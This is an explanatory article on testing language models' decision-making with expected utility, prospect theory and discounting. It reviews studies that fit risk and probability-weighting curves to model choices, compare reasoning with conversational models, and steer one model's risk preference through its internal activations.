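# Testing AI decision-making with prospect theory, hyperbolic discounting and ambiguity aversion

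## Rational choice, its known failures in people, and how a language model is asked to choose

Behavioural economics studies how people's choices depart from the theories of rational choice that economists use as their standard. Much of its evidence comes from short written questions, such as whether someone would prefer $500 for certain or a coin flip for $1,000, and whether they would prefer a sum today or a larger one next month. Large language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting one piece after another, can answer these questions too. Since 2022, researchers have asked models thousands of such questions and treated the answers as measurements of how the models decide. Whether the answers are valid measurements depends partly on the theories and partly on the mechanics of how a model comes to print "A" rather than "B".

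### Three standards and the findings that trouble them

For known odds, the standard is expected utility theory. A lottery is an option that pays stated amounts with stated probabilities, and its expected value is the sum of the payoffs, each multiplied by its probability: a coin flip for $1,000 has an expected value of $500. Expected utility is the same sum with the worth of each payoff to the chooser in place of the payoff itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* writes it, for an act *A* with possible outcomes *o*, as

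$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

and the rational act is the one with the highest total. A risk-neutral chooser, for whom utility is simply money, always takes the higher expected value. But the theory leaves room for caution. In an old example of Daniel Bernoulli's, a ticket with a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats costs 9,000. A rich man does well to buy it and a pauper does well to refuse, because an extra ducat is worth less to someone who has many. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, argued from people's answers to hypothetical gambles that the theory does not describe how people choose. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, weigh the losses more, and treat stated probabilities as larger or smaller than they are.

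For rewards that come later, the standard is exponential discounting. A reward of size *X* that arrives in *t* days has a present value of

$$V = X e^{-kt}$$

where the discount rate *k* is constant. The chooser may be as impatient as he likes, but every extra day takes off the same proportion, so the ranking of two dated rewards cannot flip merely because both have come closer. People's rankings do flip. Ainslie (1975), in *Specious Reward*, traced impulsiveness to a discount curve that drops steeply over short delays and flattens over long ones. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, built an economic model on such a curve, with the example of a saver who resolves to start saving next year and, when next year comes, puts it off again.

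Often nobody states the odds. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that anyone whose preferences among bets obey a short list of postulates acts as if they had given every event a probability and then maximised expected utility. In this theory, called subjective expected utility, the probabilities are the chooser's own, and an observer can infer them from the choices. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations, such as bets on an urn with an unknown mix of colours, in which many reasonable people's choices fit no set of probabilities. They deliberately give bad outcomes more weight than their own best estimates imply.

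All three theories constrain how choices fit together, so a single choice rarely violates them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a walker faces a 60% chance of rain. If she rates being wet 0, being dry but encumbered 5, and being dry and free 10, she should take the umbrella (5 against 4). If she rates them 2, 4 and 8, she should leave it at home (4 against 4.4), although she ranks the outcomes in the same order. An observer therefore learns very little from one answer about an umbrella or one refused coin flip. To catch a violation, a researcher needs at least two answers that cannot both come from one consistent chooser. Even then, according to the encyclopedia, expected utility theory's failure to predict people's choices does not settle how they ought to choose.

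### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. For each position in its output it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software then turns the logits into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. With *z* for a token's logit and *T* for a setting known as the temperature, the probability of token *i* is

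$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a prompt ends by asking for A or B, and A's logit is higher by 1, with every other token negligible. The model prints A in 73% of runs at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. At temperature zero the software by convention always takes the top token, so A would come out every time even if its lead were a hundredth as large. A report that a model "always" takes the sure thing therefore means little unless it also gives the temperature.

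Because of this randomness, researchers usually ask the same question many times. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put sixteen classic psychology questions to twelve models, collected 100 answers to each from every model at temperature 0.5, and treated each call as one participant. This is only loosely analogous to a human sample, because repeated calls are draws from a single distribution rather than answers from people with different histories. They show only how one model responds to one exact wording. The study also used a common filter that keeps only the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to 90%. Under this filter, an option with a probability of 92% is chosen every time. When a developer exposes the probabilities, researchers can read them directly instead of sampling, as Binz and Schulz (2022) did for part of their work in *Using cognitive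 psychology to understand GPT-3*.

Training determines which logit is higher. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) describes the usual stages. The developer first trains the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, then uses ratings from human evaluators to adjust it so that its answers win more approval. A model could acquire a lean towards the sure $500 at either stage, from text in which people explain why they took the sure thing or from raters who liked prudent answers.

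A conversational model answers immediately, so it produces the letter in a single pass through the network. Developers train a reasoning model to write out its working first. The letter then depends on the working, because the model processes all the earlier text to produce each new token. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, compared this to a person using a notepad and measured the difference on 150 trick puzzles. (For example, if a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together and the potato costs $1 more than the camera, the camera costs 20 cents, not 40.) When they told a late version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to use algebra, its correct answers rose from 5% to 28% and the tempting wrong ones fell from 80% to 29%. When they told GPT-4 not to explain its answers, its correct answers fell from 95% to 88%. An instruction such as "reply with one letter"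 can therefore change the process being tested. Asking for an explanation after the letter does not help, because later text cannot have influenced the letter.

### Matched pairs and price lists

The simplest test is a matched pair, two questions that differ only in something that should make no difference. This one adapts a pair of Kahneman and Tversky's that Bini and colleagues also used:

> You have just received $1,000. Choose (A) a 50% chance of winning another $1,000, or (B) another $500 for certain. Answer A or B.

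> You have just received $2,000. Choose (A) a 50% chance of losing $1,000, or (B) a certain loss of $500. Answer A or B.

In both questions, A leaves the chooser with $1,000 or $2,000 at even odds, and B leaves $1,500. Most people choose B in the first question, and most choose A in the second. No utility function over final wealth allows both answers unless the chooser is exactly indifferent between A and B. This exception matters more for a machine than for a person. A risk-neutral chooser is indifferent here, because every option has an expected value of $1,500, and so may give any pattern of answers. Bini and colleagues classify only choosing B both times as rational and put choosing A both times in a residual category, though a consistently risk-seeking chooser would choose A both times.

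They also placed both questions in one prompt, with an instruction to treat the scenarios as separate, so that each call would represent one participant answering both. The model's first answer is then in its context when it generates the second. Separate calls avoid this. Horton and colleagues point out that a model has no memory of earlier calls unless the researcher supplies it, so the same simulated subject can answer every version of a question without any memory of the others, which is impossible with a human subject.

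A pair of questions about delay works the same way. Laibson (2010), in *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, offers a choice between a 15-minute massage now and a 20-minute one in an hour, then the same choice with both massages delayed by a week. Someone who takes the shorter massage today but plans on the longer one next week shows a preference reversal, which a constant discount rate rules out.

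Matched pairs can expose an inconsistency but they don't give its size. For that, researchers use a price list, a series of choices between one lottery and a rising sure amount:

> Option X pays $100 with probability 50% and nothing otherwise. For each of these sure amounts, state whether you would take X or the sure amount: $10, $20, $30, $40, $50, $60, $70, $80, $90.

Someone who chooses the lottery over $20 but takes the sure amount from $30 upwards has a certainty equivalent of about $25, the sure sum they value as much as the lottery. The lottery's expected value is $50, so this person is quite risk-averse. Their choices are also consistent, since a chooser whose utility grows with the square root of money would switch at exactly $25. The list measures patience instead if $100 in 30 days replaces the lottery and sums payable today replace the sure amounts. Under exponential discounting,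 a switch at $90 implies a rate *k* of ln(100/90)/30, or about 0.0035 per day.

For a model that answers in one token, a price list can measure a certainty equivalent that is the same at every temperature above zero. The researcher puts each row in its own prompt and asks it many times. The answers split evenly at the sure amount where the two logits are equal, though temperature does affect how sharply the answers change around that amount. If a model switches back and forth down the list, it has no single certainty equivalent. Asking for the figure outright, as Horton and colleagues did for a set of $50 lotteries, is quicker but cannot reveal this switching.

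### Why researchers began asking

Some researchers want to use language models as stand-ins for people. Horton and colleagues call the model *Homo silicus*, by analogy with *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. They propose using it to pilot experiments in minutes, at trivial cost, before paying human subjects. For that purpose, a human bias in the model is useful. But in games where one player divides money between two, models without special instructions chose quite differently from the original subjects, even though the original paper was almost certainly in their training text. The team then told copies of each model to care only about fairness, only about the total, or only about their own payoff, and weighted the mixture to fit human data. On new games, this cut the mean squared error from 0.182 to 0.094.

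Bini and colleagues consider other uses of language models, in which banks build them into financial advice and AI agents take over tasks people used to do. In these uses the same bias is a defect that harms the people relying on the model. An adviser whose recommendation depends on whether a statement shows a gain or a loss serves the client badly, and an agent with authority to spend makes transactions based on the same inconsistency.

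The first studies came out as preprints in 2022 and early 2023. Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 twelve well-known psychology problems. It answered six correctly, and all twelve answers were ones a person might have given. The researchers doubted these results because the problems were famous enough to have been in the training text and tiny changes could lead the model to answer wrongly. When they listed the four cards of a logic puzzle in a different order, GPT-3 no longer solved it. They then tested GPT-3 on more than 13,000 gambles from a research data set. Only the largest version beat chance, and it did worse than people. It showed three of the six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had identified. Its choices changed between gains and losses, it favoured guaranteed outcomes even when their expected value was slightly lower, and it gave more weight to the difference between 1% and 2% than to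 the difference between 41% and 42%.

Hagendorff and colleagues had new questions written to avoid using famous ones. A late version of GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer on 80% of these puzzles, people on 55%, and GPT-4 on none.

Newer systems have superseded all of these models. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Horton and colleagues call their original GPT-3 results woefully out of date, and the GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 models that Bini and colleagues tested are also old. One contrast from the Bini study still seems worth testing on newer models. On questions about beliefs, which have a right answer, newer and larger models did better, as the trick puzzle results would suggest. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, while its predecessor got two. On questions about preferences, newer and larger models showed more of the human biases. Anthropic's Claude 2 gave the typical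 human answer to one of six questions, and the later Claude 3 Opus to four. If that pattern is real, greater capability alone will not remove these biases.

### From an answer to an attitude

Suppose that a model answers the matched pair above in the human pattern, B and then A, in 90 runs out of 100. This does not by itself show that the model treats losses differently from gains, or that it would hold on to a client's falling shares. To support those conclusions, the pattern must reflect the effect that the researcher set out to measure, not indifference or bad arithmetic. It must also persist through changes that carry no meaning, such as new labels, a new order of options or a reworded sentence. Finally, the choice must be the model's own, not a repetition of Kahneman and Tversky's published result or an imitation of an average survey respondent.

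Calling the pattern a bias then requires a standard, and it is not obvious that either human answers or expected utility is the right one for a model that will never own the $1,500. The model's answer also has to predict what it does when it advises an investor or manages an account, where nobody offers it two lettered options and the loss appears partway through a long task.

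## Risk attitude and probability weighting

Someone who values a 50% chance of $100 at only $25 may have a utility that grows with the square root of money, as in the price-list example. Or they may value every dollar equally but treat a 50% chance as if it were 25%. Expected utility theory allows only the first explanation, while prospect theory allows both, using one curve for amounts and another for probabilities. Several teams have fitted these curves to the choices of language models, but a close fit alone doesn't show that a model weighs amounts and probabilities as people do.

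### One curve for amounts and one for probabilities

The value function gives the worth of gaining or losing an amount *x*, counted from the reference point:

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\sigma} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\sigma} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

The exponent σ sets the curvature. At 1, value is simply money, and below 1, each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The loss-aversion factor λ matters only when a loss is possible. The weighting function turns a stated probability *p* into the weight that the chooser gives it:

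$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is somewhat below 1, as it usually is for people, small probabilities get more weight than their stated value and large ones get less. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) explain both effects partly by diminishing sensitivity, which means that people notice a change less the further it is from a natural boundary such as "no gain", "impossible" or "certain".

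For gains, the median values in their experiment were 0.88 for σ and 0.61 for γ. A lottery that pays *x* with probability *p* has a value of *w(p)v(x)*, so its certainty equivalent is

$$c = x \cdot w(p)^{1/\sigma}$$

With the median values, a 50% chance gets a weight of 0.42 and a 5% chance a weight of 0.13. A 50% chance of $100 is then worth about $37 for sure, and a 5% chance about $10. Switching off one curve at a time shows how much each contributes:

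| | 50% chance of $100 | 5% chance of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $50 | $5 |
| Curvature only (σ = 0.88, γ = 1) | $45 | $3 |
| Weighting only (σ = 1, γ = 0.61) | $42 | $13 |
| Both | $37 | $10 |

For the coin flip, both the value curve and the weighting curve lower the price. For the long shot, the value curve lowers the price but the weighting curve raises it by more, so the same person is risk-averse about the coin flip and risk-seeking about the long shot. Risk aversion means choosing as if a lottery's certainty equivalent is below its expected value, and this depends on both curves. Papers on language models often label σ "risk preference", which can lead readers to overlook the weighting curve.

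Together the curves produce what psychologists call the fourfold pattern:

| | Gamble | Sure alternative | Usual human choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely gain | 80% chance of winning $4,000 | Win $3,000 | The sure gain |
| Unlikely gain | 5% chance of winning $100 | Win $5 | The gamble |
| Likely loss | 80% chance of losing $4,000 | Lose $3,000 | The gamble |
| Unlikely loss | 5% chance of losing $100 | Lose $5 | The sure loss |

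At the median values, the 80% chance gets a weight of 0.61, which makes the $4,000 gamble worth about $2,270, less than the sure $3,000. If the same curves hold for losses, turning the gains into losses reverses the preferences. λ cancels in these loss choices because it multiplies the values of both options. A risk-neutral chooser would make the opposite choice from most people in both 80% cases and would be indifferent in both 5% cases.

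### From choices to curves

To recover the curves from choices, researchers need lotteries on which curvature and weighting have different effects. The studies of language models mostly use a set that Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen designed for a 2010 study of Vietnamese households. In the first series, the safer option pays $40 with 30% probability and $10 otherwise. The riskier option pays a prize with 10% probability and $5 otherwise, and the prize rises from $68 to $1,700 over fourteen rows. In the second series, the safer option pays $40 with 90% probability and $30 otherwise. The riskier option pays a prize with 70% probability and $5 otherwise, and the prize rises from $54 to $130.

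A risk-neutral chooser moves to the riskier option at a prize of $150 in the first series and takes it from the first row in the second. Curvature of 0.88 without any weighting delays both moves, to $185 and $56. With the median weighting added, the chooser counts the 10% chance in the first series as 19% and moves early, at $93, but counts the 70% chance in the second as 53% and moves late, at $72. This combination of an early and a late move indicates human-style weighting, and curvature alone cannot produce it. A third series of seven rows includes losses and is used to estimate λ.

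Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, ran this design with smaller payoffs on GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all since superseded. They showed each model a whole series at once and asked for the row at which it would switch, 300 times per model. Each set of three switching rows implies a range of parameter values, and they took the midpoint. On average, all three models were risk-averse in curvature, with exponents of 0.40, 0.69 and 0.50 in the notation used here, against 0.52 for a human sample. The models differed more in probability weighting. Under the paper's slightly different formula, Claude weighted a 10% chance as about 15% and GPT-4 Turbo as about 7%, compared with 17% for the human average.

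That study's results are limited in two ways. The prompt required exactly one switching row, so a model with no consistent preference still gave an answer that looked consistent. The curves also changed a lot when the prompt first included an instruction to imagine a person of a certain age, sex, education and so on. GPT-4 Turbo's exponent rose from 0.40 to 0.74, and the model began to overweight small probabilities. Gemini changed in the opposite direction on both measures.

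Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, put a question that the earlier work had skipped: does prospect theory describe the model's choices at all? Their procedure runs as follows. They present each of the 35 rows as its own choice between a safer option K and a riskier option U, in shuffled order, with recent choices left in the prompt. They repeat every row 256 times at temperature 0.7, which gives 8,960 choices per model, and record how often the model picks K. For any candidate values of σ, λ and γ, the theory gives each option a utility *u*, and a logistic rule turns the difference into a predicted probability:

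$$P(K) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(K) - u(U))}}$$

If the utilities are equal, the prediction is 50%. A computer then searches for the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable, a method known as maximum likelihood. With *n* picks of K out of *N* repetitions in row *i*, the quantity to maximise is

$$\ln L = \sum_i \left[ n_i \ln P_i + (N - n_i)\ln(1 - P_i) \right]$$

(There are other routes. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one in which the researchers first locate the certainty equivalent of each lottery and then choose the parameters with the smallest squared errors.)

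A search of this kind always returns some values, however badly the theory fits, so Wang and colleagues report two checks. The mean absolute error is the average gap between the predicted and the observed share of K choices. McFadden's R² compares the log-likelihood with that of a coin:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\ln L_{\text{prospect theory}}}{\ln L_{\text{coin}}}$$

They count a fit as reliable if the error is at most 0.20 and R² is at least 0.10.

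| Chooser | σ | γ | λ | Error | R² | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Vietnam) | 0.670 | 0.685 | 2.630 | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.585 | 0.753 | 0.010 | 0.332 | 0.092 | No |
| Mistral 7B | 0.534 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.155 | 0.132 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.429 | 3.645 | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.116 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.503 | 0.896 | 1.909 | 0.257 | 0.067 | No |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.598 | 0.867 | 1.213 | 0.161 | 0.225 | Yes |
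| GPT-5 Mini | 0.447 | 2.888 | 4.000 | 0.115 | 0.206 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.495 | 0.814 | 1.499 | 0.134 | 0.225 | Yes |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B fail both checks. Without these checks, the parameters can be misleading, as with Llama. Its γ of 0.753 looks like a human value, and the 95% interval for its σ is very narrow (0.578 to 0.592), but the fitted curves differ from its actual choice rates by a third on average.

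The cut-offs are also lenient. An R² of 0.10 means that the fitted theory gave the model's choices a typical probability of about 54%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Even the best score in the table, 0.225, corresponds to only about 58%. Some of this shortfall is unavoidable because no theory can predict the individual choices of a model that chooses at random, so it is useful to check the error as well. But passing both checks does not make a model human-like. GPT-5 Mini passes even though it nearly ignores long shots, which people overweight. At its γ of 2.888, a 10% chance counts as roughly 0.1% and a 50% chance as 21%.

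In Wang and colleagues' formula, a lower exponent (σ) means a more strongly curved value function, and so stronger risk aversion from this source. The values they report, between 0.4 and 0.6, therefore imply stronger aversion from curvature than people's, though they describe it as slightly weaker. Some of this apparent aversion may also be noise. Their choice rule has no separate term for randomness, so at σ = 1 it predicts that a model will pick the better option more than 9,999 times in 10,000 when the advantage is $10. If a risk-neutral model picked the better option only 80% of the time, the search would lower σ to shrink the differences between options, and the model's inconsistency would look like risk aversion.

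The prompts told the open-weight models not to reason, and allowed GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason only if they did not calculate expected values. These restrictions were deliberate, since economists want quick, intuitive answers from human subjects. But few users would impose them, so the results describe the models under unusual conditions.

### When "likely" replaces a number

Because advisers rarely give probabilities as numbers, Wang and colleagues repeated the test with words in place of the percentages. They first measured the probability each model assigned to each word by offering it a choice between, for example, a 35% chance of $100 and a "likely" chance of $100. They varied the percentage and recorded the value at which the model chose the two options equally often. "Likely" corresponded to 65% for Qwen2.5 32B, 50% for GPT-5 Mini and 42% for Llama, compared with about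 80% for people. The models mostly ranked the words in the same order, but Qwen2.5 7B put "likely" at 5% and "unlikely" at 20%.

They then replaced the numerical probabilities in the lotteries with the words, over four rounds with the five open-weight models. In the first round only the safer option used words, and the second extended this to the lotteries with losses. In the third only the riskier option used words, and in the fourth both did. If the fitted curves measured a stable attitude, replacing a number with a word of equal meaning should not have changed them. For most models σ hardly changed, but the weighting curve did. Mistral's γ rose from 0.58 to 1.41 in the third round and Llama's from 0.75 to 1.48 in the fourth, so both models switched from overweighting small chances to underweighting them.

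The quality of the fit also changed, but it did not always get worse. When both options were expressed in words, Qwen2.5 32B failed both cut-offs (error 0.256, R² 0.088), although it had been one of the two best-fitting models with numbers. Llama and Qwen2.5 14B, the two models that had failed with numbers, passed comfortably, each with an R² of about 0.34.

Some of the drift in the curves probably arises because the words only roughly match the percentages they replace. For Qwen2.5 32B, "somewhat likely" and "almost certain" replaced 10% and 90%, though the model had valued them at 46% and 97.5%. Rescaled to add up to 100%, as the procedure requires, they become 32% and 68%. With a 32% chance of the prize, the riskier option has the higher expected value in every row of the first series, so a risk-neutral chooser would never switch within it. The drift is real, but it is larger than a change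 of wording would cause if the words matched the numbers exactly.

### Reasoning models and conversational models

Wang and colleagues held reasoning back. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, let models reason and found that this divides them more sharply than anything else. They tested 20 models: seven leading ones that they treated as black boxes, seven open-weight ones of different sizes, and six snapshots from the training of Olmo 3, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI. They also put the questions to 360 people in the United States. All the questions came from three pairs of lotteries:

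| Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 and $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 |

A risk-neutral chooser would take A, A and B. Someone with the 1992 median curves would take A, B and A, so the second and third pairs distinguish the two. Ge and colleagues presented every pair as gains and as losses, in both orders, and with each of three instructions: answer with the letter only, add one sentence of explanation, or add a brief mathematical explanation. Some prompts stated the odds, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option and left the model to infer the odds. Each model received 324 questions, each asked ten times at temperature 1.

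Ge and colleagues compared pairs of choosers by correlating how often each picked a given option across all the questions. The leading models fell into two groups. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations between 0.86 and 1 with the risk-neutral chooser. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the team classes as conversational, had correlations below 0.5 with it. Correlations were above 0.8 within each group and mostly 0.6 or lower between groups. The order of the options and the gain or loss wording affected the conversational models much more than the reasoning models.

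Neither group resembled people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42, and the reasoning models were further away. People correlated with the risk-neutral chooser at only 0.14, but Ge and colleagues point out that they had picked lotteries on which people tend to depart from expected value, so that figure is not a general measure of human irrationality.

When histories replaced stated odds, every leading model became less like a risk-neutral chooser and more like people. The shift was moderate for the reasoning models and large for the conversational ones. Some of the new resemblance arose because people moved the other way, towards risk neutrality. The smaller open-weight reasoning models also shifted a lot, so reasoning alone does not prevent the shift. Many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20, so the context window was not the obstacle. A simpler difficulty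 is that short histories are misleading. In the first pair, the two expected values differ by 36 cents, while chance alone typically moves the average of a 20-payoff history by about $10. A model that correctly averages the payoffs it sees will therefore often prefer the option with the lower true expected value.

To find out why the two groups differ, Ge and colleagues compared open-weight models that come in both versions. The mathematical version of Qwen2.5 7B was far closer to the risk-neutral chooser than the ordinary version was, and the same held for the "thinking" versions of Qwen3 30B and Olmo 3 7B. They conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is the key factor. In the Olmo snapshots, the later training stages (learning from preferences between answers, then from automatically checked answers) made no systematic difference when the odds were stated. They therefore suspect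 that the difference comes from the earlier stage, in which the model imitates worked examples.

The pairs do not quite isolate mathematical training, because the reasoning versions also write out their working before answering. A model that writes "0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000" only has to compare two numbers. The Olmo training supports written working as an alternative explanation, because the conversational 7B model started from the thinking model's first snapshot and still behaved like a conversational model, even though it had already had that stage of reasoning training. It may have lost the habit of working problems out while keeping most of its mathematical ability.

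However, conversational models were often further from risk neutrality when asked for a mathematical explanation than when asked for a single sentence. But the prompt asked for the letter "plus" an explanation, and a calculation written after the letter cannot change it. An experiment that let a conversational model calculate before answering, or stopped a reasoning model from doing so, would better distinguish between the two accounts.

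### What a perfect fit leaves open

Ge and colleagues also fitted prospect theory to their data, with an extra parameter for how decisively a chooser follows the difference in utility. This avoids the confusion of noise with caution. They tried two versions of the formula. One has separate decisiveness parameters for gains and losses, and the other has λ and a single decisiveness parameter. With stated odds, the results for GPT-5.1 and for people were:

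| Chooser | Version | σ | γ | Correlation of fit with choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Separate decisiveness | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | With λ | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| People | Separate decisiveness | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| People | With λ | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

Both fits for GPT-5.1 are essentially perfect, but they imply opposite risk attitudes. With a curvature σ of 0.87 and a probability-weighting parameter of 0.81, the model is mildly risk-averse in curvature, overweights small chances, and would value a 50% chance of $100 at $44. With 1.33 and 1.16, it is risk-seeking in curvature, underweights small chances, and would value the same lottery at $59. The version with separate decisiveness is also internally inconsistent, because its published 95% interval for σ, 1.28 to 1.35, excludes its published estimate of 0.87.

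GPT-5.1 picks the better bet nearly every time, so its answers to the gain questions show only three preferences: A over B, A over B, and B over A. Many pairs of curves, including σ = γ = 1 (risk neutrality), produce these rankings and therefore fit perfectly. The curves are hardest to measure when a chooser always picks the same option in a given question, because its answers never show how close the choice was. The remedy is to ask many more questions near the point of indifference, as a price list does.

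In the version with separate decisiveness, people and GPT-5.1 have almost identical curves (0.87 and 0.79 for people, 0.87 and 0.81 for GPT-5.1), even though their choices have little in common. In the version with λ, the human curves become extreme. The 95% interval for the human γ runs from 0.01 to 2.21, which covers nearly every proposed attitude to probability. The human data also pool 360 individuals, so the fitted curves may not describe any one of them. Ge and colleagues warn against reading the parameters as precise estimates and base their argument on the split between the two groups of models, which both versions support.

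Comparing how well formulas fit can also mislead. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, offered nine chat models choices between sure amounts and 50:50 gambles of up to £12. Five of them, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble in at least 94% of cases when it had the higher expected value and in at most 10% when it had the lower. Prospect theory still fitted best for eight of the nine models, because it could account for small departures from expected value. The main departure was a tendency to take the sure amount when the expected values were equal, which a tie-breaking rule could explain without a value function. The experiment also could not show the shape of the weighting curve, since every gamble had the same odds.

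Language models may commonly prefer the sure option, or the gamble, regardless of the stakes. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) compared three formulas for models' choices: expected value, prospect theory, and prospect theory with added terms for a general tendency to take or avoid gambles regardless of the amounts. The version with the added terms performed best. Without such terms, a researcher may attribute a fixed preference for one kind of option to the curvature of the value function or to probability weighting.

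To support the claim that an AI model weighs probabilities as people do, a probability-weighting formula would have to fit the model's choices better than simpler formulas do, across lotteries with a wide range of odds. The fitted curves would also have to fall within a narrow range whichever version of the formula the researcher chose, predict choices on new lotteries, and hold when the odds were given in words instead of numbers. None of these studies shows a model that meets all these conditions.

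### Mapping and steering one model's preferences

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, mapped a model's preferences without having to choose a formula for them. Every gamble in their study pays $0, $50 or $100, so three probabilities that add up to 1 describe it fully, and each possible gamble is a point in a triangle. They repeatedly gave Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight conversational model from Google, two gambles to choose between, keeping the one it chose and replacing the other with a new random gamble. Across 3,000 such choices, the chosen gambles fall most often in the parts of the triangle that the model prefers, so their density gives a map of its preferences. This assumes that the odds of choosing one gamble over another depend only on a fixed attractiveness of each, which is the logistic rule in another form.

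The two theories predict different maps. With three fixed payoffs, expected utility is a weighted sum of the probabilities, so the lines joining equally good gambles must be straight and parallel. Under cumulative prospect theory (the 1992 version), the lines bend and fan out. Zhu and colleagues found that Gemma's map matched neither pattern. This evidence is only suggestive, because they compared the maps by eye and drew prospect theory's map using a single set of human parameters, and other values might have come closer. Asking the model for the most it would pay for each gamble also gave a much coarser map than its choices did, so the map depends on the question as well as the model.

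They then looked for the preference inside the network. For each gamble, they asked Gemma to describe its appeal in one word and recorded the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers at each layer. They used regression to find the combination of numbers that best predicted the gamble's place on the map. This combination is a direction in the model's internal state, and the researchers could add or subtract varying amounts of it while the model ran. On the four gambles of the fourfold pattern, adding it made Gemma more likely to take the risk and subtracting it made Gemma less likely to. A direction derived from the answers about willingness to pay also worked. A cruder one, built from the contrast between words such as "danger" and words such as "safety", had little effect.

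The risky option is A in the published sample prompt, so if the researchers never reversed the order, a push towards the letter A would look the same as a taste for risk. But the same directions also changed the model's ratings, from 1 to 7, of how risky 150 everyday acts are, and those answers involve no A or B. When the researchers pushed Gemma towards risk and had it complete a sentence about stealing a cable television connection, it called this "a slightly more minor offense" than other thefts. So something in the network influences how Gemma handles risk, both in gambles and elsewhere, and researchers can turn it up or down without retraining. This is better evidence of a general disposition than a well-fitting curve. It also shows that a model can have such a disposition when its choices match neither of the standard theories. A σ or γ fitted to those choices would then describe the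 disposition poorly.

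## Loss aversion

Many people refuse a coin flip that wins $110 on heads and loses $100 on tails, although it is worth $5 on average. Prospect theory explains this by loss aversion, which is measured by λ, how many times as much a loss weighs as a gain of the same size. If λ is 1, winning $100 and losing $100 cancel out. Tversky and Kahneman published a median λ of 2.25 in 1992.

A refusal can have other causes, though. Risk aversion is the broader term, and people show it even when they cannot lose anything. In expected utility theory, it comes from the diminishing value of extra wealth, which hardly matters at these stakes. Someone with $20,000 and logarithmic utility of wealth would accept an even chance of losing $100 or gaining about $100.50. Diminishing sensitivity, the curvature set by σ, does not explain the refusal either. It shrinks a $100 gain and a $100 loss by the same proportion,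 so the two still balance. In choices among losses alone, it makes people more willing to gamble.

A dislike of gambling itself is harder to tell apart from loss aversion. Suppose someone demands an extra $20 before betting at all, but otherwise treats gains and losses alike. They need $40 to risk $20, which looks like a λ of 2, and $220 to risk $200, which looks like 1.1. Researchers therefore have to vary the stakes. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) plots the smallest acceptable gain against the size of the loss. The slope of the line is λ, and its height at a loss of zero is a fixed "entry fee" for gambling. For a small Qwen3 model with reasoning switched on, the slope indicated little loss aversion. An entry fee appeared when the researchers pushed the model's internal state towards fear.

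### The coin-flip test

The simplest measurement of λ asks how large a gain *G* someone needs before they accept an even chance of losing *L*. If the two halves of the coin flip get equal decision weights, the chooser is indifferent when

$$\tfrac{1}{2}G^{\sigma} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda L^{\sigma}, \quad\text{so}\quad G = L\,\lambda^{1/\sigma}$$

If value is proportional to money (σ = 1), a chooser with a λ of 2.25 needs a 50% chance of winning $225 to accept a 50% chance of losing $100. With the same λ, they need about $251 at the 1992 curvature (σ = 0.88) and $506 at σ = 0.5. The ratio of gain to loss at which people start accepting therefore depends on curvature as well as λ. Unequal decision weights also change it. If a 50% chance is weighted as 0.45 for the loss and 0.42 for the gain, the gain needed at σ = 0.88 rises from $251 to $272.

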